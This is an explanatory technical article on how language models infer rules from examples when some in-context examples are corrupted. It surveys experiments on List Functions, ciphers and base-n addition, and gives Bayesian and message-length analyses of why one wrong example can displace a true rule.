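# Why language models can fail to generalise from inferred rules when a few observations are corrupted

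## Inferring a rule from examples, some of which are wrong

Rule induction is working out a general rule from a limited set of examples, as a clerk does when reconstructing a discount formula from a few old invoices. Large language models can often do this too, writing down a rule that connects a handful of inputs and outputs and applying it to new inputs. But real examples contain mistakes, because people mistype figures, instruments drift and annotators choose the wrong label. If one or two examples in ten are wrong, a model may state a different rule, or alter the right one to fit the mistakes, and then give wrong answers on new inputs.

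### A small task with one wrong output

Suppose a learner sees these eight pairs of lists and has to work out how to get from input to output.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [3, 8, 5] | [3, 8] |
| 2 | [7, 1, 4, 9, 2] | [7, 1, 4, 9] |
| 3 | [6, 2, 9] | [6, 2] |
| 4 | [5, 0] | [5] |
| 5 | [4, 9, 2, 6] | [4, 9, 6] |
| 6 | [1, 7, 3] | [1, 7] |
| 7 | [8, 8, 0, 5] | [8, 8, 0] |
| 8 | [2, 6, 4] | [2, 6] |

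The true rule is "remove the last number", and seven of the outputs follow it. Example 5 should end in [4, 9, 2], but somebody has changed the 2 to a 6, and nothing in the list marks the change.

A learner who gets this right states the true rule and treats example 5 as a mistake. The rule is very short in Python, where `x[:-1]` means everything in the list x except its last item.

Another learner might fit all eight examples by adding an exception: "remove the last number, but if the list begins with 4, remove the next-to-last number instead". No other input begins with 4, so the exception accounts for the one example that breaks the simpler rule without affecting the others. The patched rule therefore fits the examples better than the true rule does.

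A learner can also start from the odd one out, example 5, and infer a different rule. That example turns [4, 9, 2, 6] into [4, 9, 6], removing the third number. The third number is also removed from each of the four lists that have exactly three numbers. "Remove the third number" therefore fits five examples, and a learner who knows that some examples may be wrong can dismiss the other three as errors. Setting example 5 aside relies on the same freedom to discard evidence, so that freedom alone does not prevent the learner from inferring the wrong rule.

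On new lists the rules come apart, though not always:

| New list | Remove the last number (true rule) | Same, with the clause about 4 | Remove the third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| [9, 3, 1] | [9, 3] | [9, 3] | [9, 3] |
| [4, 1, 7] | [4, 1] | [4, 7] (wrong) | [4, 1] |
| [6, 0, 2, 8, 3] | [6, 0, 2, 8] | [6, 0, 2, 8] | [6, 0, 8, 3] (wrong) |

An exception clause does more harm the more often its condition holds. A clause that named the exact list [4, 9, 2, 6] would give the wrong answer only for that list. The clause about lists beginning with 4 gives the wrong answer for a little under one in ten lists of random digits. "Remove the third number" is right for three-number lists and wrong for nearly everything else, so a test of mostly short lists would miss the problem.

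### The task stated formally

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem without noise. An unknown function f turns each input x into an output y. The learner sees some pairs (the seen examples) and proposes a rule f̂, which the experimenter then judges on pairs the learner has not seen (the test examples). *Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds corruption, so that y ≠ f(x) for some of the seen examples. The learner succeeds if f̂(x) = f(x) on the unseen inputs. The noise rate is the share of seen examples that are corrupted, which is one in eight (12.5%) in the list task.

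Under this definition, agreement with the seen examples is evidence of success but doesn't guarantee it. The patched rule fails even though it reproduces eight outputs, one more than the true rule, which succeeds. Whether the learner should have avoided the patched rule depends partly on the instructions. Someone who asks for "a rule that maps these inputs to these outputs" without mentioning mistakes has literally asked for the patched rule. Li, Wang and colleagues included the warning "Note that some examples may be wrong" in their prompts, and Qiu and colleagues tested models with and without a warning.

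Computer scientists studied this situation long before language models. In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987), each example has a label, and the learner has no information about the noise rate except that it is below one half. (At exactly one half, yes-or-no labels would be random.) Angluin and Laird assume that a sampling procedure first produces a correct example and that noise then acts on each example independently. The number of errors can therefore vary from one small set to another. If each of ten examples has a 10% chance of corruption, about 35% of such sets contain no errors and about 26% contain two or more. Experiments with language models usually fix the number of errors instead, so "10% noise" means exactly one bad example in ten.

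Corruption can also make the task impossible. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses simple rules for rewriting strings of letters. Theorists have shown that a certain set of correct examples, called the characteristic sample, is always enough to identify such a rule. One example, for strings made only of a and b, is the rule "change an a to b when it comes right after a b". Its characteristic sample consists of all strings of up to two letters with their outputs. The rule changes only one of these strings, turning ba into bb. If an error turns that output back into ba, the whole sample fits the rule "leave everything as it is", and no learner could find the true rule from those examples alone. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that, with so few examples, their alterations may leave a task ill-defined. A wrong answer after corruption is therefore not necessarily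 a failure of reasoning. It helps to know whether the remaining correct examples still single out the true rule, as they do in the list task, where examples 2, 4 and 7 all count against "remove the third number".

### Predicting an output, stating a rule and applying it

A learner can handle new cases without stating any rule. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of solving puzzles made of coloured grids. Induction finds a function that explains the seen examples, then runs it on the new input. Transduction goes straight from the seen examples and the new input to an output. Given [6, 0, 2, 8, 3], a transductive model would write only [6, 0, 2, 8]. That answer is right, but it doesn't show whether the model would treat a list beginning with 4 in the same way.

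Anyone can check a stated rule against the seen examples before using it. Li, Hu and colleagues build their inductive method on this check. The model writes many candidate programs, and the procedure keeps those that reproduce every seen output. This is reasonable for their puzzles because the examples are correct. On the list task above, the same filter would reject "remove the last number" and keep the version with the exception clause.

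Finding a rule and applying it are separate skills too. A model might write "remove the last number" and then, on a long list, drop two numbers by accident. To keep such slips out of the measurement, experimenters usually give the rule to an interpreter, which is ordinary software that executes it. The interpreter in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues has no access to the seen examples, so the text of the rule has to contain everything needed to produce an output. Li, Wang and colleagues require the rule as a Python function and count a task as solved only if the function gives the right output on every test example. Task accuracy is the share of tasks solved. This measure is strict, because a single list beginning with 4 would make the patched list rule fail a ten-example test.

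*MatheMagic* (2025), a benchmark of arithmetic with altered rules, includes a way to tell the two skills apart within one response. The experimenters take the rule from the model's explanation and check whether executing it reproduces the given examples and, separately, whether it matches the true rule. Corrupted examples complicate the first check, because the true rule should not reproduce them.

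### Kinds of corruption

"Noise" covers several things that call for different responses from a learner.

The simplest kind of error is random replacement. Qiu and colleagues replace one or two numbers in the correct output list with others, which is how example 5 was altered. Li, Wang and colleagues do the same to numbers in lists and to letters in enciphered words. Two such errors in the same set will usually point to two different rules, neither of which explains much else, and this gives the learner a way to recognise them. But a random replacement can happen to match the output of another simple rule, as in example 5, where the altered output is exactly what "remove the third number" would give.

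A second kind of corruption replaces the correct output with that of a rival rule. Li, Wang and colleagues use addition in base 7, 8 or 9, where digits carry over at 7, 8 or 9 instead of at 10. In base 7, 34 + 62 = 126, and the corrupted example gives the everyday sum, 34 + 62 = 96. An attentive learner could catch this error, since base 7 has no digit 9. But 36 + 64 = 100 contains no such clue, although the base-7 answer is 133. Rival-rule corruption is harder to handle than random replacement because the bad examples agree with one another. Three wrong sums all support ordinary addition, a coherent rule that appears many times in any language model's training data. The learner must therefore choose between two consistent sets of examples, the larger of which is correct, rather than spot isolated mistakes in one set.

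With measurement error, nearly every example is slightly wrong. Someone who hangs weights on a spring and records how far it stretches will get readings of the form y = f(x) + ε, where ε is a small error that varies from one reading to the next. The noise rate isn't useful here because nearly all the examples are corrupted, so the learner needs to consider the typical size of the errors instead. No sensible rule will reproduce the readings exactly, so the learner looks for one that passes close to all of them and is suspicious of any that fits perfectly. Much everyday inference is like this. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists scientific reasoning, forecasting and diagnosis among the tasks that require uncertain conclusions from sparse and noisy data.

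A method that suits one kind of error can do harm with another. Discarding the example that fits worst is sound when the error is a typing mistake. With measurement error, it throws out a reading about as good as the rest. When the wrong examples follow a rival rule, it helps only if the learner has already chosen the correct rule.

### Hypotheses and priors

A hypothesis is a candidate rule, written in words or as a short program. "Remove the last number" and "remove the third number" are hypotheses, as is the version with the clause about 4. Because a learner can always add more exceptions to a rule, more hypotheses fit any set of examples than anyone could list, and the learner needs a criterion other than fit to choose among them. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025), a survey of reasoning in language models, therefore includes a measure of complexity in its definition of inductive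 reasoning, along with the examples and the space of possible hypotheses.

A prior does this job in terms of probability. It is the plausibility that a learner assigns to each rule before seeing any examples. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, modelled human concept learning in this way, with a language of logical rules as the space of hypotheses. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, applied the approach to list puzzles like the one above, the source of the List Functions tests that researchers now give to language models. Their learner weighs each hypothesis H against the data D by Bayes' rule:

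p(H | D) ∝ p(D | H) × p(H)

Here p(H) is the prior, which is higher for shorter programs, and p(D | H) is the probability of seeing these examples if H is the true rule. If the learner assumes that every example is correct, p(D | H) is zero for any rule that misses even one, so example 5 rules out "remove the last number". A noise model, which is an explicit assumption about how often and in what way examples are wrong, prevents this by giving an imperfect fit a small probability instead of zero.

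The measure of simplicity and the noise model both depend on choices that are easy to overlook. Rule and colleagues point out that a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to express it. Their learner has a basic operation that removes the first number of a list but none that removes the last, so removing the last number requires a recursive program, though it takes only a few characters in Python. Their noise model assumes that errors delete numbers from the end of a list and append others. Changing [4, 9, 2] to [4, 9, 6] therefore takes one deletion and one addition. Changing the 4 instead would take three of each, so it has a much lower probability under the model, although a typist could make either mistake with a single keystroke.

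A language model learns its prior over rules implicitly from its training text, in which some rules appear constantly and others hardly ever. Before it sees the examples in a prompt, it therefore treats ordinary addition as much more likely than addition in base 7.

### Examples in a prompt and examples in training data

The experiments of Qiu and colleagues and of Li, Wang and colleagues put the examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. Learning a task from such examples is called in-context learning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes it as learning new patterns from examples in the prompt without updating the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Because the weights stay the same, a bad example in one prompt does not affect how the model responds to a new prompt without it.

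*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) offers one account of why a model trained to continue text can infer a rule from examples. To continue a document coherently, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, a hidden "concept" that ties the text together. Given a series of examples, it infers the concept they share in the same way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies this view to large models, proposing that training supplies the concepts and the prompt shifts belief among them. On this account, a corrupted example is a part of the document that doesn't fit the shared concept, and the model has to infer the concept despite it.

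The examples can also be part of the model's training data. A corrupted example then contributes to the weights, and its influence lasts into every later conversation. The formal problem is the same, with an unknown f and some pairs for which y ≠ f(x), but a prompt might hold eight examples and one error, whereas a training set can hold millions of examples and thousands of errors. The model also learns through many small adjustments that nobody reads as a stated rule.

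## What a few corrupted examples do to accuracy and stability

A prompt usually contains ten or fewer examples, so a single mistake makes up at least a tenth of the evidence. Its effect depends a good deal on the model, the task and how the experimenter asks for the rule. One bad example in eight cut the task accuracy of Claude 2, a model from 2023, by nearly two thirds. But GPT-4o, from 2024, solved more Caesar ciphers with one bad example in ten than with none. These results come from the two main experiments on the question, by Qiu and colleagues and Li and colleagues.

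### One bad example in eight

Qiu and colleagues used the 250 tasks of List Functions. For each task the model saw eight examples and stated a rule in words, which a language model then translated into Python so that an interpreter could run it on eight test examples. With one, two or four of the seen examples corrupted, task accuracy (in %) fell as follows:

| Model and procedure | No errors | 1 of 8 corrupted | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
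|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, single guess | 42.4 | 38.8 | 23.6 | 12.4 |
| GPT-3.5, rule refinement | 35.6 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude 2, rule refinement | 36.0 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 4.4 |

Rule refinement here means a loop of up to three rounds. In each round, the model proposes five rules, the interpreter runs them on the seen examples, and the model revises the rule that reproduced the most outputs. Claude 2 solved 90 tasks this way when the examples were clean and 33 when each set contained one bad example.

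GPT-4 looks much sturdier, losing only nine tasks out of 106 to the first error, but this result comes from a run without the refinement loop used for the other two models. Qiu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with the loop. It solved 61.2% of the clean tasks, and they describe its performance with a single bad example as "substantially worse". The loop picks rules by how many seen examples they reproduce, including corrupted ones, so it may well account for some of the damage to GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Even without the loop, a second error brought GPT-4's total loss to 44% of its clean accuracy.

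The models still got some test examples right on some of the tasks they failed. Claude 2's share of correct answers on individual test examples fell by 16.9 points (from 42.8% to 25.9%), while its share of solved tasks fell by 22.8 points. Every task has eight test examples, so the two figures would have fallen equally if the new rules had got everything wrong. Assuming that its results on the other tasks stayed the same, Claude 2 must still have got about a quarter of the test examples right on the tasks it no longer solved. The same calculation gives almost the same result for GPT-3.5. A rule with an exception clause could produce this pattern, but so could a different rule that agrees with the true one on some lists.

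GPT-4 solved some tasks even with half of its examples corrupted, a rate at which yes-or-no labels would be random. It helped that the outputs were lists, because random errors in lists rarely fit the same wrong rule, and few simple rules match the four examples left intact.

### Warnings, and a comparison with people

Qiu and colleagues found that warning GPT-4 about noisy examples helped it in the refinement loop, but it was still much less accurate than with clean examples. They plot these results without giving the numbers.

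They also asked how people cope with the same problem. For 50 of the tasks, three crowdworkers each wrote a rule, working from eight examples of which one was corrupted. Three other workers then compared each human rule with the model's. They judged which was clearer and which had more "supportiveness", meaning a better match with the examples. Qiu and colleagues counted how often each side's rules won the comparison or came out equally good, and compared that share with the share for clean examples:

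| Change from clean examples | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Supportiveness, with warning | −31.3% | −33.6% |
| Supportiveness, no warning | −57.6% | −38.9% |
| Clarity, with warning | −16.9% | +1.4% |
| Clarity, no warning | −18.1% | −7.6% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that noise generally hurts the model more than it hurts people. That is a fair reading of the results without a warning. With a warning, the rules' fit to the examples fell by about the same amount for both, and slightly more for people. The clarity ratings still favour people, but they deserve little weight because the raters barely agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.15 for clarity and 0.54 for supportiveness.

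A more basic difficulty is that supportiveness doesn't measure accuracy. A judge who checks rules against all eight examples might give a patched rule the top score and the true rule a lower one. Neither team ran the human rules on test examples, so we can't tell from their experiments whether people find the true rule more often than a model does when an example is wrong. Li and colleagues list the lack of a large human study under noise among the limitations of their work.

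### Ciphers, sums and lists with up to three errors in ten

Li and colleagues gave their models ten seen examples, with none, one, two or three corrupted examples placed at random positions, and checked each rule on ten test examples. They used the 250 List Functions tasks, 100 tasks for each of the number bases 7, 8 and 9, and 100 for each of three ciphers. The Caesar cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. Atbash reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z and B becomes Y. The Keyboard cipher replaces each letter with the one at the same position in keyboard order, so A becomes Q and B becomes W.

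In the main comparison, the model had to write the Python function without reasoning first. The table gives task accuracy (%), averaged over three runs.

| Task | Model | No errors | 1 of 10 corrupted | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List Functions | GPT-4o | 39.9 | 36.9 | 31.9 | 26.1 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 43.1 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 |
| Caesar | GPT-4o | 68.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 64.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 50.0 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 11.0 |
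| Atbash | GPT-4o | 48.0 | 34.7 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 21.7 | 15.3 | 21.3 | 16.7 |
| Keyboard | GPT-4o | 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 25.0 | 15.7 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

On List Functions, accuracy falls steadily as bad examples are added. One bad example lowers it by two or three points, close to GPT-4's drop on a single guess in the earlier experiment, and three lower it by roughly a third of its clean value. These results are probably the best guide to how a few random errors affect a model of that period when it has to answer at once, because they rest on more tasks than the results for any one cipher and cover many different rules.

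Accuracy on the ciphers is much more erratic. DeepSeek-V3 lost half of its Caesar tasks to a single bad example, even though the remaining examples contained enough evidence to find the rule. Any correctly enciphered letter reveals the shift, and nine intact words supply dozens of them. When Li and colleagues let the model reason in writing before it gave the function, it solved 80.5% of the Caesar tasks with one bad example, only 4 points lower than with clean examples. So the collapse seems to come from having to give a function immediately. But on the Keyboard cipher with one bad example, written reasoning lowered the model's accuracy from 15.7% to 5.0%. On List Functions, reasoning raised accuracy, but the first bad example then lowered it by 6.4 points instead of 2.3.

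GPT-4o's improvement on the Caesar cipher is harder to explain. Its accuracy varied by only about half a point between runs, so the seven-point gain didn't come from one lucky run. But rerunning the same prompts doesn't show how much swapping one correct word in each prompt for another correct word would change accuracy. Models can be sensitive to such changes, and seven tasks in a hundred isn't a large shift. The gain shrank to one point when GPT-4o reasoned in writing. Li and colleagues take fluctuations like this as a sign that the models are sensitive to conflicting patterns, but sensitivity to any change in the prompt would also explain them. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, also improved with noise, going from 6.3% on clean Atbash examples to 16.0% with three errors. A bad example might conceivably steer a model away from a wrong rule it would otherwise have settled on, but the experiment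 doesn't test this.

The arithmetic tasks are missing from the table because neither model could solve any of them without written reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 solved most of them with written reasoning, but including one everyday sum among the ten examples lowered its accuracy by 6 points in base 7, 13 in base 8 and 14 in base 9. The effects on GPT-4o were inconsistent, with accuracy falling from 22% to 8% in base 8, rising from 3% to 8% in base 9 and staying at 3% in base 7.

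### The same score on different tasks

A model can keep its overall score while solving a different set of tasks. To detect this, Li and colleagues introduced the consistency score, the share of tasks with the same outcome in both conditions:

consistency = (tasks solved both times + tasks failed both times) / all tasks

The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025 that reasons at length before it answers. It solved 65 of the 100 Atbash tasks with clean examples and also 65 with one bad example in ten, but they were not the same 65. With the bad examples, R1 failed 15 tasks that it had solved with clean ones and solved 15 that it had failed. It solved 50 tasks both times and failed 20 both times, which gives a consistency score of 70%.

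Whether 70% is low depends on how often the outcomes would match by chance. If the outcomes in the two conditions were unrelated, each with a 65% success rate, R1 would solve a task both times in 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25% of cases and fail both times in 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25%, so the outcomes would match 54.5% of the time. The observed score is 15.5 points above that, out of a possible 45.5, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of about 15.5 / 45.5 = 0.34. This is Cohen's kappa again, applied to two runs of a model instead of two human raters.

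| DeepSeek-R1 | Atbash (100 tasks) | List Functions (250 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved both times | 50 | 165 |
| Failed both times | 20 | 54 |
| Solved only with clean examples | 15 | 25 |
| Solved only with one bad example | 15 | 6 |
| Consistency score | 70.0% | 87.6% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 54.5% | 59.6% |
| Chance-corrected agreement | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The correction for chance agreement matters most when a model solves nearly everything or nearly nothing. When GPT-4o wrote the function straight away, it solved 4.7% of the Keyboard tasks with clean examples and 3.7% with one error. Two unrelated sets of outcomes at those rates would agree about 92% of the time because nearly every task is a failure in both, so a high consistency score would mean very little.

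The corruption clearly did some harm on List Functions, where R1's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 68.4%. Of the 31 tasks whose outcome changed, 25 changed for the worse. If the two conditions were equally hard, each of those tasks would have been equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least that lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand trials. Many outcomes also changed on Atbash, but they split evenly between better and worse, so they give no sign of net harm. Li and colleagues interpret the number of changes as instability caused by noise.

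### How much of the instability is due to corruption

To support that reading, we would need to know how often outcomes change when nothing is corrupted, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose R1 always solves 35 of the 100 Atbash tasks, never solves 5, and has an even chance on each of the other 60. Given the same clean prompts twice, it would solve 65 tasks each time on average. About 15 tasks solved in the first run would fail in the second, and about 15 that failed in the first would be solved in the second. These figures match the table, even though none of the examples is wrong.

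The real R1 may behave quite differently, but the experiments do show signs that repeated runs differ. Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero for their direct comparisons, which makes a model pick the most probable next word at each step and should give nearly the same answer every time. Even so, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on clean Atbash examples had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three runs. Results on individual tasks may have varied more, since gains and losses cancel out in the total.

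However, the consistency scores of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 generally fell as the noise rate rose, except on tasks that the models could hardly solve. Ordinary variation between runs would not explain this trend. Part of the fall is unavoidable, because a model whose accuracy drops by 14 points must change its outcome on at least 14% of the tasks. But Li and colleagues found that consistency fell more sharply than accuracy, so corruption probably adds some instability of its own, though it is impossible to tell how much without the clean baseline.

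The researchers also counted how often GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 solved each List Functions task over twelve attempts, three at each noise level. Results were most mixed on tasks that people find moderately difficult, and the models occasionally solved some hard ones. The counts show which tasks have unstable results, but they pool clean and corrupted runs, so they don't isolate the effect of corruption. A task that a model has an even chance of solving would look unstable even if none of the examples were corrupted.

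Both teams corrupted examples in place, so each error also replaced a correct example. With one error in ten, the model had nine correct examples instead of ten. If the missing example was the only one that ruled out a plausible alternative rule, the model might have failed even without the error. Qiu and colleagues found in preliminary tests that giving more than eight examples didn't improve performance, which suggests that losing a spare example often makes little difference. Going from eight to seven could still matter for some rules.

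A fuller experiment would run each task under several conditions and compare them:

| Seen examples | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| The original ten good examples, run again | Variation between identical runs |
| Nine of them and a different good example | The effect of changing one example, with nothing wrong |
| Nine of them alone | The effect of losing a good example |
| Nine of them and a bad example | The condition that Li and colleagues tested |
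| All ten and an extra bad example | A bad example with no loss of good ones |

The most informative comparison is between replacing one of ten correct examples with a wrong one and replacing it with a different correct one. Testing several random errors per task would also help, since a single error can happen to support a rival rule. The first row would require no new runs for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, because Li and colleagues already ran each model three times on clean examples and need only compare those runs task by task.

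In *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, Si and Zhang (2026) ran some of these controls on a conventional search program rather than a language model. The program infers rules for editing text by looking for the rule that misses the fewest examples, and it breaks ties by choosing the simplest. On 79 public tasks with three examples each, they searched for the most damaging way to alter the set. Deleting two examples made the program fail on one task, while rewriting the outputs of two examples made it fail on all 79. Adding two bad examples to the three good ones made it fail on only one, presumably because the good examples still outnumbered the bad. For this program, wrong examples did far more damage than missing ones, at least once they formed a majority.

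Si and Zhang also compared errors chosen to do harm with random ones. On eight tasks they built to be fragile, a single chosen edit made the program fail every time, while a random typing error did so in about 10% of trials. On 141 tasks from an outside collection, the rates were 5.7% for chosen edits and 1.0% for random typing errors. A language model may not weigh examples as this program does, but experimenters could run the same comparisons on one.

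### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either of the two main experiments on models released in 2026. *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a benchmark published in October, still cites Li and colleagues for the study of rule induction from noisy examples. It is therefore unknown how often a current leading model would lose the right rule when one example in ten contains a random error. The figures for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are a poor guide because models have improved so much since.

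The closest test on recent models is a small one that Si and Zhang ran alongside their main study. They gave language models 20 text-editing tasks, each in a clean version and a version with one chosen edit, and asked for the output for a new input. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every clean task right and every edited task wrong.

The tasks made a drop from 100% to 0% almost inevitable, because in each one only a single example distinguished the true rule from a rival, and that example was the one changed. Suppose the rule is "keep the first word" and the examples turn Ada Lovelace into Ada, Max Planck into Max, Amy Winehouse into Amy and Grace Hopper into Grace. Only the last example rules out "keep the first three letters". If its output is changed to Gra, the rival rule fits all four examples and the true rule fits three. A careful person would choose the rival as well.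 The result shows that the newest models follow the wrong rule when a deliberately chosen error makes it the best explanation, but not how they would respond to a random error that nine other examples contradict.

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested small open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families on two tasks. In one, the model sees sums such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and has to work out whether the question mark stands for plus, minus or times. In the other, it learns which colour a made-up word refers to. They corrupted one example out of four, six or eight, tried every position in the list, and compared each corrupted prompt with a clean prompt built in the same way. The corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58 in the worst case. Accuracy fell even when the other seven examples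 in the prompt were correct.

Losing one good example can hardly explain the damage to the larger Qwen model, which has four billion parameters. It solved 99% of the operator tasks with four clean examples and all of them with eight, so seven good examples should have been enough. The damage also depended on where the bad example stood in the list, although the order of the examples carries no information about the rule. Li and colleagues placed their errors at random, which avoided a systematic bias from position but would still have made outcomes vary more from task to task.

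Jiao and colleagues then looked at the operator tasks that a model got right with clean examples and wrong with a corrupted one. In these tasks, 81% of the larger Qwen model's wrong answers matched the operator in the corrupted example, as did 71% of those from the Llama model with three billion parameters. If the corrupted example had only confused the models, their wrong answers should have been split fairly evenly between the two wrong operators, with some calculation errors. Most of the time, these models had adopted a rule that one example supported and all the others contradicted.

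## Why one bad example can defeat a rule that fits all the others

If a learner assumes that every example is correct, a single wrong example forces it to reject the true rule, however well it reasons. It can keep the true rule if it allows for errors, even if it assumes they are rare.

### Demanding a perfect fit

Angluin and Laird start from a simple learner. It has a finite list of candidate rules, collects examples with yes-or-no labels and picks any rule that agrees with every example. This works well when the labels are correct, because a bad rule is unlikely to agree with every example in a large sample. A rule that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of agreeing with 50 random examples.

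When a learner chooses from a fixed list of rules, a single wrong label may leave no rule that fits every example. The learner then has no answer, but the failure makes it obvious that something is wrong. A language model writes its own rules, so it can keep adding exceptions until its rule fits every example, including the mislabelled one, with no sign of a problem.

Angluin and Laird's remedy is to pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. Suppose each label has a probability η of being wrong. In the long run, the true rule disagrees with a share η of the labels. Now take a rule that is wrong on a share d of inputs. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, which happens at a rate of

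d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

As long as the noise rate η is below one half, every wrong rule eventually disagrees with more of the labels than the true rule does. At 10% noise, a rule that is wrong on a fifth of inputs disagrees with 26% of the labels, while the true rule disagrees with 10%.

This remedy works only if the set of possible rules is limited, though. In the list task, a learner that only counts disagreements would still choose the patched rule. If rules can be arbitrarily long, the learner must also penalise longer rules.

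### One misfit against one extra clause

Suppose rule A fits seven of eight examples, and rule B, which is A plus an exception clause, fits all eight. Writing the clause takes 20 bits (20 yes-or-no choices), and each bit halves the rule's prior probability. Before the learner sees any examples, A's prior probability is therefore about a million (2²⁰) times B's.

The learner also needs a noise model. Let each output be wrong with probability η, and let a wrong output be equally likely to be any of 1,000 possibilities. The probability of the data under each rule is then

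p(D | A) = (1 − η)⁷ × η/1,000

p(D | B) = (1 − η)⁸

Multiplying by the priors and dividing gives the odds of A against B:

2²⁰ × η / (1,000 × (1 − η))

| Assumed noise rate | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | B wins outright |
| 0.01% | B by about 10 to 1 |
| 0.1% | Roughly a tie |
| 1% | A by about 11 to 1 |
| 10% | A by about 117 to 1 |
| 30% | A by about 449 to 1 |

The learner doesn't need an accurate estimate of the noise rate. It will choose A if it assumes any rate from 1% to 30%, and will prefer B only if it expects fewer than about one error in a thousand outputs. If it assumes a noise rate of exactly zero, it will reject A whatever the prior.

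The length of the clause matters much more. If the clause took 10 bits instead of 20, the odds would favour B by about 9 to 1 at a noise rate of 10%. Since the length of a rule depends on the language used to write it, two learners with the same noise model could reasonably disagree about whether the eighth example is a mistake.

The number of possible outputs also matters. With yes-or-no labels there is only one way to be wrong, and A would be favoured by more than 100,000 to 1. With 1,000 possible wrong outputs, the noise model gives each one very little probability, so a clause that predicts the odd output exactly gains a lot. But a clause that spells out that output needs about 10 bits to pick it out of 1,000, which cancels most of the gain. The dangerous clauses are short ones that derive the odd output from the input, such as "remove the next-to-last number instead".

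### Paying for the exception in the rule or in the data

The same comparison works as a sum of lengths. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, treat an explanation as a message in two parts. The sender first states a rule and then states the examples, using a code that assumes the rule is true. The total length in bits is

−log₂ p(H) − log₂ p(D | H)

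Because the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, the rule with the shortest message is also the one with the highest prior times likelihood. At 10% noise, an output that fits the rule costs about 0.15 bits and one that doesn't costs about 13.3. Leaving out the text of rule A, which both messages contain, the costs are:

| Bits needed for | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| The exception clause | 0 | 20.0 |
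| Outputs that fit | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| The output that doesn't fit | 13.3 | 0 |
| Total | 14.4 | 21.2 |

The difference is 6.9 bits, which is equivalent to the same factor of 117. The learner needs extra bits to account for the odd example, whether in the data or in the rule, and here it needs fewer if it does so in the data.

If the clause also accounts for a second odd example, B becomes the favoured rule by about 77 to 1, because leaving both examples unexplained would take about 26 bits more than fitting them, while the clause still takes 20. A learner of this kind can therefore pick up genuine exceptions if they recur, but it has no good way to recognise one from a single case unless the clause takes very few bits.

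Sharma and colleagues work through a small example in which the learner has to say which whole numbers from 0 to 9 belong to a set. The learner is told that 2 and 5 belong and 3 does not, so the rule "it belongs if it is prime" gets one of the three wrong. The whole message takes 17.5 bits, of which 2 name the property "prime" and 6.5 state how reliable the rule is. With so few examples, the noise rate can take more bits to describe than the rule.

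### Errors that agree with one another

So far the odd output has matched no other simple rule. Now suppose there is a rival rule about as simple as the true one. Only examples where the two rules give different outputs can be used to tell them apart. For instance, 12 + 13 = 25 in both base 7 and ordinary addition, so this sum doesn't show which rule is being used.

On an input where the rules differ, a correct output favours the true rule by about 13 bits, using the noise model above. A random error usually fits neither rule, so it costs both the same and changes nothing. An output produced by the rival rule favours the rival by 13 bits. If d examples distinguish the rules and k of those are corrupted, the true rule's lead in examples is:

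- d − k if the errors are random
- d − 2k if they come from the rival rule

The true rule keeps some advantage over a rival rule when errors are random, as long as at least one uncorrupted example distinguishes the two. If the errors instead follow the rival rule, more than half of the distinguishing examples must be uncorrupted.

Suppose a learner sees ten sums in base 7, five of which come out differently in ordinary addition, and somebody corrupts three of those five:

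| Sums that each rule fits | No errors | Three random errors | Three everyday sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 7 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Ordinary addition | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The noise rate is 30% in both corrupted sets, and base 7 fits seven sums in each. But in the last column ordinary addition fits more, so a careful learner with no other information would choose it. Ordinary addition probably also has a higher prior probability. If that advantage were 20 bits, base 7 would need to fit two more sums than ordinary addition to overcome it, and it still does in the set with random errors.

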